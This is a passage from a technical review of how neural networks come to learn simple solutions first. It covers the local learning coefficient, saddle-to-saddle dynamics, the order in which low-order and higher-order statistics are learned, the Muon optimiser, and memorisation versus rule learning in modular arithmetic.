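Results from these small networks give reasonable support to the claim that complexity tends to rise as loss falls. To support the stronger claim, that a network learns one thing before another because of the balance between loss and LLC, an experiment would have to rule out explanations in which the LLC is only a by-product.

At the start of training, most of a network's parameters can change slightly with little effect on the loss. As the network learns, more of them have to take particular values. Any process that gradually added useful structure would therefore tend to raise the LLC, even if the structure it added depended on something other than simplicity, such as how strongly each pattern affects the gradient.

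The observations so far don't distinguish these explanations well. Hoogland and colleagues leave establishing a causal link between the LLC and the development of structure to future work. In other studies, Carroll and colleagues used LLC estimates to help explain why some regression transformers start with a general method and later specialise, and Elliott and colleagues adapted the estimator to reinforcement learning.

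A more direct test would be an intervention, like the one Lee and colleagues used to study a related question, how individual training examples affect a small linear network. They removed an example for a short period of training and found that the loss changed most when they removed it at the time their theory had identified as most important. A comparable experiment for the LLC would change the architecture so that one of two solutions became more complex while both kept the same loss, then test whether the network learned them in a different order. It would also have to keep the gradients at the start of training similar, because a difference in gradients could also change the order.

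Researchers could also calculate the loss and LLC of the candidate solutions before training and predict which ones the network will visit. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, most evidence involving the LLC is retrospective, meaning that researchers detect a transition after training and match it to a known event. The review found no demonstration that the LLC can predict a transition.

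## Why would gradient descent visit simple solutions first?

Gradient descent can reach simple solutions first when all of a network's weights start close to zero. The network then learns the strongest patterns in the data fastest, and has barely begun to learn the weaker ones by the time it has learned the strong ones. It is simple early in training because most of what it could represent is still close to zero. This explanation does not involve a posterior. Researchers can follow the process exactly in linear networks.

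### How one pattern grows

A two-layer linear network computes y = W₂W₁x, multiplying its input by one weight matrix and then another. A single matrix could represent the same maps, but training two is a nonlinear process because each matrix multiplies the other. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved this case for uncorrelated inputs with equal variance. They used the singular value decomposition to split the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs, and its singular value s measures how strongly the two go together. In data about living things, a strong mode might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish.

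For suitable starting weights, the modes evolve independently. Let a be the strength with which the first layer picks up a mode's input pattern, and b the strength with which the second layer turns it into the output pattern. The network's own version of the mode then has strength u = ab, and the mode adds ½(s − ab)² to the loss. Gradient descent with very small steps gives

da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab)

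Each layer's growth is proportional to the other layer's weight, so neither can grow quickly while both are small. If a and b start equal, they stay equal, and

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population growing towards a limit. While u is far below s, it grows exponentially at a rate of about 2s, but from such a small base that the loss hardly changes. It then rises rapidly and levels off as it approaches s. Starting from u₀, it reaches half its final value at about

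t = (1/2s) log(s/u₀)

Apart from the logarithm, the time is proportional to 1/s, so a mode that is twice as strong takes about half as long. This depends on the second layer, because with a single layer the equation would be du/dt = s − u, and every mode would cover the same fraction of its distance in the same time. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) draws the same contrast between the stage-like curves of deep linear networks and the simple exponential approach of shallow ones.

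### A staircase with two steps

In this example, two modes with s = 3 and s = 1 both start at a strength of one millionth. The loss starts at 4.5 + 0.5 = 5. The values in the table come from the exact solution.

| Time | Strong mode | Weak mode | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.0000 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.0001 | 4.55 |
| 2.5 | 1.56 | 0.0001 | 1.53 |
| 3 | 2.87 | 0.0004 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
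| 6 | 3.00 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 3.00 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 3.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

Between times 3 and 5, the weak mode grows more than fiftyfold, but the loss barely changes because the mode is still too small to affect it much.

The loss plateaus when the network is near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. The first saddle is at the origin, where all weights are zero. The loss falls if a and b move away from zero with the same sign, and rises if they have opposite signs. At the second saddle, the network has learned the strong mode and the weak one is still at zero. This is the best possible map of rank one, where the rank is the number of modes a map uses. Saxe and colleagues note that all such partial solutions are unstable as long as the hidden layer has room for another mode. Training can stay near one for a long time,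 but a small push in the right direction is enough to move it away. Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics. In a linear network, it produces maps of increasing rank, starting from zero.

### Small weights and depth

The steps are distinct only if the weights start small enough. In the example, the weak mode is at 0.03% of its final strength when the strong one reaches 90%. If both had started at 0.1 instead of a millionth, the weak mode would be at 42% by then, so the curves would overlap and the plateau would disappear.

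*The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely, 2019) calculates how small the starting value must be for a network to learn values in sequence. In its simplified model, each value the network has to learn is the Nth power of a single weight, where N is the depth. Two values count as learned in sequence if the larger nearly reaches its target before the smaller has moved much. At depth two, the starting value must shrink exponentially as the two targets get closer together. At depth three or more, it only has to shrink polynomially.

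How small the weights must start for learning to proceed in clear steps depends heavily on depth. Suppose the targets are 1.1 and 1, and the larger value has to reach 90% of its target before the smaller reaches 10%. Solving the equations for this case shows that at depth two each weight must start below about 6 × 10⁻¹¹, which is too small to be a practical choice. At depth four, 0.16 is small enough. Two layers can still produce clear steps if the targets are far apart. For targets of 3 and 1, a starting weight of about 0.08 is small enough.

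### Beyond linear networks

Mathematicians have proved the full sequence for diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own chain of weights and never mixes with the others. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) credits the proofs to Berthier and to Pesme and Flammarion, who showed that the inputs become active one after another when the starting weights are vanishingly small. The theory is less complete for networks in general, but there is now a common explanation of why the saddles exist.

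*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) starts from the fact that a wide network contains copies of narrower ones. A network with two hidden units computes the same function as a network with one if the second unit's weights are zero, or if both units have the single unit's input weights and divide its output weight between them. If the gradient is zero in the narrow network, it is also zero in the wide copy, so the narrow network's best solution becomes a point of zero gradient in the wide network. This point is usually a saddle, because the extra unit could still lower the loss. Units with identical weights also receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as one unit while the network moves towards such a point.

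In this account, a solution is simple if a network with few units could express it, and what counts as a unit depends on the architecture. Zhang and colleagues count rank in linear networks, kinks in ReLU networks, kernels (small reusable filters) in convolutional networks, and heads in attention layers.

Linear networks and attention layers also grow one unit at a time for different reasons. In linear networks the cause is the data, as in the example above. In a simplified attention layer without the usual softmax step, it is largely chance differences in the starting weights. A rough model is dv/dt = v², where v is the size of a head. If one head starts at 0.02 and another at 0.01, the first reaches 1 at time 49, when the second is still below 0.02, so a twofold difference has grown to about fiftyfold. Zhang and colleagues predicted from this that adding heads would shorten the plateaus,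 because the largest starting values would be closer together, but that widening a linear network would make little difference. Their simulations confirmed both predictions, and also confirmed that giving all modes the same strength removes the later plateaus in linear networks but not in attention layers.

Zhang and colleagues state limits to this explanation. The saddles exist in deep networks too, but the analysis of how training moves between saddles covers only two-layer networks. Networks with large random starting weights generally don't behave this way, and networks with smooth tanh units probably don't either. In tanh networks, the weights line up along one direction early in training, but nothing keeps them lined up afterwards.

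Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) proved in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* that, along the direction in which a deep ReLU network can leave the origin fastest, the weight matrices of the deeper layers are close to rank one. In layer ℓ, the largest singular value exceeds the others by a factor that grows like ℓ^(1/4). This growth is slow, reaching only 3 at layer 81, and the early layers may have higher rank. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that after this first step training visits further saddles of gradually increasing rank.

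Rawal and DeWeese calculated how long the first escape takes in deep networks with smooth units. The time depends on how many layers start with small weights, not on the total number of layers. If two layers start at scale ε, it grows like log(1/ε), as in the linear case. If r ≥ 3 layers do, it grows like ε^(−(r−2)), so with four small layers, making the weights ten times smaller makes the escape take a hundred times longer. They also found that a network with a single output leaves the first saddle only once, with all the features of the target growing together in fixed proportions. Berthier, Montanari and Zhou (2023), in *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks*, point to a similar restriction in linear networks. A linear network with one output can't learn several modes one after another, because it has only one nonzero singular value.

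Nonlinear networks with one output can still learn in stages, for a different reason. Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz studied this in 2023 for functions that depend on only a few of d inputs, each equal to +1 or −1. Any such function is a sum of products of inputs. They defined its leap as the largest number of new inputs that the network must learn at once when it learns the products in the best order. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of one, because each product adds one new input. The product x₁x₂x₃ on its own has a leap of three. They conjectured that training time grows like d raised to the power of the leap, or like d² if the leap is smaller than two. With 100 inputs, that would make x₁x₂x₃ about 100 times slower to learn than the longer sum. They proved a version of this for two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs, trained with a modified form of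 SGD. These networks learn the relevant inputs in a series of saddle-to-saddle steps.

Learning part of a lone product of this kind doesn't reduce the loss, since no smaller set of its inputs predicts anything. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) summarises earlier findings that standard networks learn such products in a sudden transition, after gradual progress that doesn't show in the loss curve. The order of learning here depends on whether there is a path of useful intermediate steps, and the free energy formula has no term for such a path.

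### Is this the Bayesian order?

Linear networks allow a direct comparison, because they are among the few networks whose learning coefficient is known exactly. Statisticians call the two-layer case reduced-rank regression. For M inputs, H hidden units, N outputs and a true map of rank r, Aoyagi and Watanabe derived the formula

λ = MN/2 − (M + N − H − r)²/8

with an extra 1/8 if M + N + H + r is odd. Liu and Suzuki (2024), in *Learning under Singularity*, list it together with the formulas for networks in which one layer is much larger or smaller than the others. The version above applies when the size of each layer plus r is no more than the combined size of the other two. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, gives the general formula for deeper linear networks. With ten units in every layer, the two formulas give these values:

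| Rank of the true map | λ, two layers of weights | λ, four layers of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5 | 31.5 |
| 1 | 40 | 35 |
| 2 | 42 | 38 |
| 5 | 47 | 45.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 |

A regular model with the same number of weights would have a λ of 100 for two layers and 200 for four. At lower ranks λ is still smaller, because the weights that would carry the missing modes can vary more freely. Depth increases the advantage of low rank. From rank zero to rank ten, λ rises by 12.5 with two layers and by 18.5 with four. So the same linear maps are simple in both accounts, and in both, depth strengthens the preference for them.

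They also agree on the order in the two-mode example, at least in a rough calculation. The calculation uses the λ for each rank from the two-layer column and assumes Gaussian output noise with a standard deviation of 10, so converting the squared-error losses to log loss divides them by 100. Learning the strong mode then lowers the log loss by 0.045 and raises λ by 2.5, while learning the weak one lowers the log loss by 0.005 and raises λ by 2. By the rule for critical sample sizes, the posterior moves from rank zero to rank one at about 320 data points, and from rank one to rank two at about 3,230.

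This agreement is weaker evidence for a common cause than it seems, because the two processes favour modes with a large s for different reasons. In training, these modes grow faster. In the posterior, they remove more loss, ½s², for about the same increase in λ. The weak mode takes about 2.8 times as long to train as the strong one but needs about ten times as much data, because training time depends on 1/s and the critical sample size depends mainly on 1/s².

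Gradient descent and the Bayesian posterior can move through the ranks differently when the modes are almost equally strong. Suppose there are ten modes, with strengths of 1.00, 1.01 and so on up to 1.09. Gradient descent from small enough weights learns them one at a time, so it passes through every rank. For the posterior, each further mode removes nearly as much loss as the one before, but later modes add less to λ. The intermediate ranks therefore lie above the lower convex hull, and the posterior jumps from rank zero to rank ten at about 1,700 data points.

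### A saddle has no learning coefficient

A deeper problem with this comparison is that it uses λ at a saddle, where λ is not defined. The formula gives λ for a rank-one map when the true map also has rank one. In the two-mode example the true map has rank two, so the rank-one solution is a saddle. The definition of λ requires the volume V(ε) of nearly optimal settings to shrink to zero with the tolerance ε, which doesn't happen at a saddle. For example, in the single-mode case, a and b have the same sign in half of any small ball around the origin, and the loss throughout that half is lower than at the origin. The volume therefore never falls below half the ball, and there is no exponent to measure.

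Aoyagi therefore defines λ only at parameters that minimise the loss. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, use a form of the free energy expansion that assumes the data come from a distribution the model can represent. They stress that λ is not a continuous function of that distribution. In the two-layer network above, λ is 40 if the second mode is exactly zero and 42 if it has any strength, however slight.

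It may be reasonable to use the rank-one value while n is small, because no finite dataset is enough to tell a very weak mode from one of zero strength. But the approximation fails at the critical sample size of 3,230, where the calculation uses it. There, the weak mode reduces the loss by 0.005, about 16 times the tolerance 1/n that determines which settings matter. The better settings are also right next to the saddle, with no ridge in between, so it's unclear where one phase would end and the other begin. For the same reason, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which pairs each transition in training with one in the posterior, does not strictly apply to a plateau at a saddle.

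The gap affects measurements as well as theory, because near a saddle the LLC sampler can easily move to parameter settings with lower loss, as it sometimes did in the polygon network.

### Changing the optimiser

The dynamical account predicts that a different training rule may change the order in which training visits solutions, even with the same network and data. The Bayesian account cannot make this prediction. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) examined it for Muon, an optimiser that has become popular because it trains networks quickly. DeepSeek, for example, used Muon for its language model DeepSeek-V4.

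The gradient for a weight matrix is itself a matrix, with strong and weak directions. Muon keeps the directions but makes their strengths approximately equal before it updates the weights. Spectral gradient descent is an idealised version that makes them exactly equal and leaves out Muon's momentum, a running average of past gradients. Under spectral gradient descent, a and b in the two-layer linear network grow at the same constant speed for every mode. If they start from almost zero and time is scaled so that this speed is 1, u is t² until it reaches s, so a mode takes time √s to learn. With strengths of 3 and 1, both modes grow together until time 1, when the weak one is complete and the loss has fallen from 5 to 2. The strong one finishes later, at about 1.7, and the loss never plateaus along the way.

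Dragutinović and colleagues credit this result to Vasudeva and colleagues. They also proved a similar one for simplified attention layers, where spectral gradient descent learns all the heads at once. The network, the data, the loss surface and each solution's LLC are the same under both training rules, so loss and LLC alone can't determine the order in which a network learns.

To test whether this affects what networks rely on, they trained a convolutional network on images of handwritten digits. Each image also contained a shortcut, a bright pixel whose position revealed the answer. They then tested the network on images where the digit and the pixel indicated different answers. With SGD, the network relied on the digit alone for much longer than with Muon, and it still favoured the digit at the end of training. With Muon, it ended up favouring the pixel.

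This contradicted earlier claims that Muon and Adam are better than SGD at avoiding such features. But SGD had the higher best accuracy on images without the pixel only when the pixel was faint. When it was bright, Muon did better. Learning the strongest feature first helps if that feature is the intended one and hurts if it is the shortcut.

The order also affected whether networks found structure shared by several tasks. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small transformer to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3, then tested it on steps of −2. It handled the new step nearly as well as the practised step of 2 when trained with SGD, but did badly when trained with Muon. In a linear network that had to connect seven kinds of input to seven kinds of output, SGD found a single rank-four map that also worked for pairs absent from the training data, while spectral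 gradient descent memorised the training pairs.

These are small networks and tasks designed to have a hidden common structure, and Dragutinović and colleagues leave open what Muon does at larger scale. They also note that nobody yet knows how to train large models with plain SGD, because the training becomes unstable. Theorists' clearest account of "simple first" is therefore for an optimiser that developers can't use for their largest models.

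## Do networks learn low-order statistics before higher-order ones?

Linear networks can only use correlations between single inputs and outputs, but images and text also contain patterns that involve many inputs. The order of a statistic is the number of inputs it combines. Experiments on images and text mostly show that networks use low-order statistics first, though it is less clear that simplicity is the reason.

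Two classes of three-pixel images, with each pixel white (+1) or black (−1), can differ in statistics of different orders. If the first pixel is white more often in one class, the classes differ in their means, which are first-order statistics. The classes could instead have every pixel white half the time, but with the first two pixels usually matching in one class and usually differing in the other. The means are then equal, and a classifier needs the covariance of those two pixels, a second-order statistic. If the class depends only on the product of all three pixels, like the lone product in the previous section, the difference is third-order, and no single pixel or pair helps predict the class.

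A cumulant is the part of a statistical pattern that lower-order statistics don't account for. A Gaussian distribution has no cumulants beyond its mean and covariance, so researchers can use Gaussian data to remove everything above second order.

In text, the order of a pattern is the number of words in it, so "York" is first-order, "New York" is second-order and "New York City" is third-order. Runs of n words or tokens are called n-grams. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) proves that n-gram frequencies are the same kind of statistic as the averages used for images. If each position in a text is represented as a list of zeros with a single 1 for the word that occurs there, the entry for "New" in one position times the entry for "York" in the next is 1 when the pair occurs and 0 otherwise. The average of this product is therefore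 the frequency of the pair.

### A constant, then a linear classifier

The first evidence concerned functions, not statistics. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, trained networks on yes-or-no tasks, such as telling animals from objects in photographs. They asked how much of a network's success a linear classifier could explain. Such a classifier adds up weighted pixel values and compares the total with a threshold. Their measure is

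I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

where F is the network's answer, L the linear classifier's answer and Y the correct one. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If F adds nothing about Y once L is known, the second term is zero and the linear classifier explains all of the network's success.

The linear classifier explained almost all of the network's performance until the network performed as well as the classifier. On a harder task, which split the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 photograph collection into two groups of five, the share was 80% at that point. A random classifier that was equally informative about the labels explained only 31%. This control is fairly weak, since its answers are just the correct labels with random errors. It shows that the overlap doesn't come from accuracy alone, but the network could still learn linear patterns first because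 they are the strongest in the data.

In an even earlier stage, a network gives the same answer to every input. For squared error, the best such answer is the average label. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, found this stage in linear and convolutional networks, and saw signs of it in people who practised a categorisation task over three days. In linear networks, this stage occurs because strong modes grow faster, as described in the previous section. A bias term responds identically to every example, so it strengthens the mode that carries the average output. In the case the paper solves exactly, the bias term raises the squared singular value of that mode by one. The constant stage can also appear without bias terms if the inputs have enough in common.

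### Training on copies of the data

In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) considered the simplicity of the data's statistics rather than the simplicity of functions. They proposed that networks trained to classify with SGD use statistics of increasing order as training goes on, and named this the distributional simplicity bias.

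To test this, they made synthetic copies of CIFAR-10. For the crudest copy in their main experiment, they sampled each class from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real images in that class. The resulting images look like coloured noise. They made two more realistic copies with image generators. They then trained the same network from the same starting weights on each copy and on the real images, and tested every trained network on real images. If the network uses only means and covariances at first, training on the Gaussian copy should initially work as well as training on the real images.

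It worked just as well for about 50 steps. Training on one generator's images worked as well as training on the real ones for about 1,000 steps, and training on the better generator's images did so for about 2,000. Refinetti and colleagues found the same ordering in a simple two-layer network, several convolutional networks and a vision transformer. It also held for a network that started with large, strongly correlated weights because it had already been trained on another image collection. This matters because the theory of saddle-to-saddle dynamics generally requires small starting weights.

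The evidence is cleaner for first- and second-order statistics than for higher-order ones. A distribution with a nonzero third or fourth cumulant also has nonzero cumulants of higher order, so the generators could not produce images whose nonzero cumulants stopped at either order. Equal accuracy also doesn't prove that two networks use the same features.

Diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise, show the same pattern. In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) trained one on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. For about the first 1,000 training steps, it removed noise equally well from real images and from Gaussian samples with the same mean and covariance. After that, it did better on the real images.

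### Skill that fades

Belrose and colleagues reversed the experiment by training on real images and testing on synthetic ones. In one test, they edited photographs so that the mean and covariance of one class matched those of another, changing the pixels as little as possible. An edited aeroplane still looks roughly like an aeroplane to a person. But after about 1,000 training steps, one type of network assigned more than 40% of the edited images to the class whose statistics they had been edited to match, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing.

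The other test used images that matched a class's low-order statistics but were otherwise as random as possible. Accuracy on images that matched only the first-order statistics peaked earlier in training, and at a lower level, than accuracy on images that also matched the covariances. Both then fell, often below chance. Network size made little difference. The decline was small on very simple datasets such as handwritten digits, probably because means and covariances are enough to produce recognisable digits.

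This decline can be reconciled with an earlier finding by Nakkiran and colleagues that networks keep what they learned in the linear stage even after they fit every training example. They tested retention on ordinary images, where low-order and higher-order patterns usually indicate the same answer, so a network could keep giving that answer while coming to rely on higher-order patterns. The synthetic images reveal this change because they contain only the low-order patterns.

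### Single words, pairs and longer runs

Language models also learn low-order statistics first. Belrose and colleagues tested checkpoints of the Pythia models on artificial text that matched the token or token-pair frequencies of real text but was otherwise random. The loss reached a low point between training steps 64 and 256, earlier for the single-token text than for the token-pair text. It then rose until about step 1,000 and fell again, probably because the models had learned to infer the artificial text's statistics from context.

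The broadest evidence comes from *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025), which compared the probabilities that 1,418 language model checkpoints gave to words with those words' n-gram probabilities. The models had 14 million to 12 billion parameters. At first, their predictions correlated best with the frequencies of single words, which, like a constant answer, don't depend on the input. They then correlated best with the frequencies of word pairs, and so on up to runs of five words. The correlation with shorter runs declined afterwards, and it declined more in larger models.

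Michaelov and colleagues trained a transformer and two non-transformer architectures, Mamba and RWKV, on the same text in the same order. From step 80 onwards, the correlation between the models' predictions was at least 0.93. The order of learning therefore doesn't depend on attention, but it might come from the training data, since all these models were trained on ordinary, mostly English text.

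N-grams cover only neighbouring words. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, studied interactions between words anywhere in a passage. They built a simplified transformer that, with n layers, can represent interactions only up to order 2^(n−1) + 1. They used versions with two, four and six layers to rewrite children's stories, which gave them copies limited to interactions up to orders 3, 9 and 33. Then they trained a standard transformer to fill in missing words in the original stories and tested it on the copies.

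| Highest order in the copy | What happened to the test loss |
|---|---|
| 3 | Hardly changed after 10,000 steps |
| 9 | Levelled off at about 30,000 steps |
| 33 | Still falling at 100,000 steps |

A small GPT-style model that predicted the next word learned these statistics in a similar order. The main weakness is that Rende and colleagues made the copies by repeatedly replacing words in real stories, and they can't rule out that some higher-order structure survived.

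Artificial tasks show sharper steps. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), small transformers had to infer three-word statistics from the input sequence. Their loss plateaued for long periods, first while they behaved like single-word predictors and then while they behaved like two-word predictors. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) gives a reason for such plateaus, with a proof for a simplified transformer in which each first-layer head retrieves the token a fixed distance back. With some heads switched off, this transformer predicts from a shorter history, and the loss is almost flat around those parameter settings. This resembles the previous section's explanation, in which a wide network lingers near the best solution of a narrower one.

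### Is this the loss–complexity tradeoff?

For the tradeoff to explain the order of learning, two numbers would need to have the right relationship for each statistical order k. One is the loss of the best predictor that uses only statistics up to order k, which is easy to find for text. Belrose and colleagues report that the entropy of Pythia's training text is 2.89 bits per byte given only token frequencies and 2.04 given pair frequencies as well, so using pair frequencies lowers the loss by 0.85 bits per byte.

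The other number, the LLC of the solution, is harder to get. A network that predicts only from pairs is not at a minimum of the loss on real text, because it could lower the loss by using earlier context, and λ is defined only at a minimum. Researchers could instead train the network on artificial text that contains only pair statistics and estimate λ there, then do the same for triples. With both numbers for each order, they could check whether the solutions lie on the lower convex hull and whether training reaches them in the predicted sequence. The λ from artificial text would be an approximation, since the LLC depends on the data.

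None of the experiments above measured both numbers. Hoogland and colleagues came closest, but they estimated the LLC of the whole network on ordinary text rather than the LLC of a separate solution for each order.

If networks stored n-grams in tables, we could calculate λ instead of measuring it, since λ is half the number of parameters in a regular model. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, a table of single-word frequencies has about a thousand free parameters, a table of pairs has about a million and a table of triples has about a billion, so λ would grow about a thousandfold with each order. If pairs lowered the loss by 1 and triples by a further 0.5, the posterior would switch to pairs at about 8 million words and to triples at about 24 billion. But a network can treat similar words alike and learn only the common triples, so its λ could grow much more slowly.

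Low-order statistics sometimes come first even when λ can't be the reason. Refinetti and colleagues trained a single artificial neuron to separate two classes. It first used the difference between the class means, then corrected for the covariances, then for fourth-order cumulants. Its decision boundary stayed a straight line. A single neuron trained on a Gaussian copy of the data should behave as a regular model, with λ equal to half its number of weights, whether the copy matches only the means or also the covariances. These solutions would then have the same complexity, so there would be no tradeoff between complexity and loss. The same order appeared when they varied the number of training examples, n, instead of the number of steps, so even an order that depends on n need not come from differences in λ.

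Bardone and colleagues made a more exact comparison using artificial data with d dimensions, which look like Gaussian noise except in two hidden directions. The first direction has larger variance, which shows up in the covariance. The second has the same variance as the rest but a non-Gaussian distribution, which shows up only in statistics of order four or higher. They proved that a denoiser with one hidden unit, trained by a form of SGD that keeps its weight vector at length one, finds the first direction after slightly more than d samples. If the two hidden signals are independent, it needs at least about d³ samples to find the second.

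The gap comes from the start of training, when a random direction in d dimensions has an overlap α of about 1/√d with any hidden direction. The gradient towards a second-order pattern is proportional to α, while the gradient towards a fourth-order pattern is proportional to α³. With d = 100, α is about 0.1, so the fourth-order gradient is about a hundred times weaker even if the two patterns are equally strong.

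The free energy formula gives no such gap. For a Bayesian learner that knows what kind of pattern to look for but not where, either direction takes d − 1 numbers to specify, so finding it adds (d − 1)/2 to λ. Suppose d is 100, the variance in the first direction is doubled, and a coin flip between two values supplies four fifths of the variance in the second. The first pattern then lowers the log loss by about 0.15 and the second by about 0.17. The formula's two leading terms give critical sample sizes of about 2,500 and 2,200, so the higher-order pattern comes slightly earlier. SGD would need on the order of a million samples to learn the higher-order pattern. In this example, gradient descent learns the low-order pattern first because it shows up in the gradient sooner, not because it is simpler in the theory's sense.

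Bardone and colleagues also proved that SGD can find both directions in slightly more than d samples if the two signals are positively correlated and the starting overlaps have the same sign. Learning the first direction then helps SGD learn the second. They suspect that such interactions matter in real images, because their diffusion model moved beyond Gaussian statistics much sooner than it would have if this required on the order of d³ samples.

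### Simple, or just frequent?

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise a different objection, that networks may simply favour patterns that occur unusually often, and that nature or the way people collect data makes those patterns mostly low-order. A word occurs at least as often as any pair that contains it, and a pair at least as often as any triple that contains it. Belrose and colleagues similarly suggest that low-order statistics account for much more of the loss at the start of training, so gradient descent can reduce the loss more by learning them.

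Frequency is only partly a rival explanation to the tradeoff, because it already enters the free energy through the loss. A pattern that saves 2 units of loss on 1% of words lowers the average loss by 0.02. The disagreement is over whether λ also matters. An experiment with two artificial languages could test this. Suppose that learning the pair patterns adds 50 to λ, that learning the triple patterns adds 500, and that the two are independent. The designer of each language chooses how much loss each set of patterns removes.

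| | Language 1 | Language 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss removed by pairs | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Loss removed by triples | 1 | 1 |
| First if only order matters | Pairs | Pairs |
| First if only the loss removed matters | Triples | Triples |
| First under the tradeoff | Triples | Pairs |

The tradeoff predicts that networks will learn triples first in the first language but pairs first in the second. In the first language, each unit of loss removed adds 5,000 to λ for pairs and 500 for triples, compared with 100 and 500 in the second. To test this, experimenters would have to measure λ rather than assume it, and give both patterns similar gradients at the start of training.

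Existing theory counts against the simplest version of the objection, in which the variance a pattern explains is all that determines when the network learns it. In the function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ from the previous section, each term accounts for a third of the variance, yet the theory of Abbe and colleagues predicts that the network learns x₁ first and the triple product last. Similarly, the patterns in the two hidden directions remove similar amounts of log loss, but SGD needs vastly different numbers of samples to learn them. Both results favour an explanation based on gradients, and neither shows that λ plays a part.

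The objection still holds for natural language, because n-gram order and frequency are so closely linked. Hoogland and colleagues tracked a fixed set of common three- and four-token sequences, so we can't tell from their results whether the model learned rare pairs before or after common triples. Researchers could check this with public checkpoints such as Pythia's, by comparing when a model learns rare pairs and common triples that reduce total loss by the same amount. If the model learned both at about the same time, frequency would be enough to explain the order of learning.

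## When is memorising simpler than finding the rule?

A table of word pairs needs more parameters than a table of single words because it has more entries. Any lookup table grows with each item added, while a rule that covers all the items stays about the same size. Memorising is therefore simpler than using the rule only when the list is short.

Suppose a network can fit its training data perfectly either by memorising the items or by following a rule. If each memorised item fixes two parameters, it adds 1 to λ. If the rule has a λ of 200, the two solutions are equally complex at 200 items. Memorising 50 items is a quarter as complex as the rule, while memorising 1,000 is five times as complex. Both solutions have the same loss, so, ignoring lower-order terms, the posterior puts more weight on the one with the lower λ.

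This calculation departs slightly from the theory's assumptions, because the free energy formula holds λ fixed while the number of data points n grows, but here every new data point also lengthens the list. One way round this is to treat the training set as the whole distribution and ask which solution is simpler on it. The problem doesn't arise if the items are a fixed set of M tasks and the network trains on more and more data from them, because M and n can then vary separately.

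### Adding on a clock

Much of the evidence comes from modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. For a modulus p, there are p² possible addition problems. Researchers train a network on some of them and test it on the rest.

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measure the storage needed for memorising in bits. Storing n arbitrary answers, each with V possible values, takes n log₂ V bits. Half of the division table modulo 113 contains 6,328 answers at about 6.8 bits each, so memorising it takes roughly 43,000 bits.

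The rule for modular addition is much more compact than a memorised table of every sum. Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that a small transformer which had learned modular addition placed the numbers around a circle and added them by adding angles. Such a network has to learn a position for each of the p numbers, so its complexity should grow with p, but not with the number of sums in the training set. Tian (2025) proved in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* that 2p − 2 hidden units are enough to represent the rule in a two-layer network, if the weights can be complex numbers. Memorising every sum with its own unit would take p² units. For p = 113, 224 units are enough for the rule, while memorising would take 12,769.

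At a hackathon in Melbourne in October 2023, researchers tested whether LLC estimates show this difference. They trained small networks on addition modulo several primes p, and the estimated LLC grew almost exactly in proportion to p. To get networks that could only memorise, they replaced the answers in the addition table with random ones, but kept the answers for a + b and b + a the same. The estimated LLC then grew roughly with p², and for tables of up to 25 numbers it was close to the number of memorised entries, apart from a constant offset.

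The LLC estimates for addition were up to about twice the theoretical value for a single copy of the rule. The networks usually learned several copies at different frequencies, but the number of copies had little effect on the estimates. At the largest modulus, separate runs learned between four and seven copies, and their estimates were within about 10% of one another.

The two sets of measurements hardly overlap, though. The random tables had at most 40 rows, and the primes started at 23. The quadratic fit also got worse above 25 rows, where the networks had trouble memorising everything. So the growth rates are better established than the point where the two curves cross.

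Cullen and colleagues also found that, in networks whose hidden units square their inputs, the final LLC was proportional to both p and the number of hidden units, even though networks of every width learned to generalise. Size had much less effect in the hackathon networks. A rule's LLC may therefore stay fixed as the dataset grows but differ between architectures. Cullen and colleagues infer that their wider networks don't just add redundant units to the narrow network's solution.

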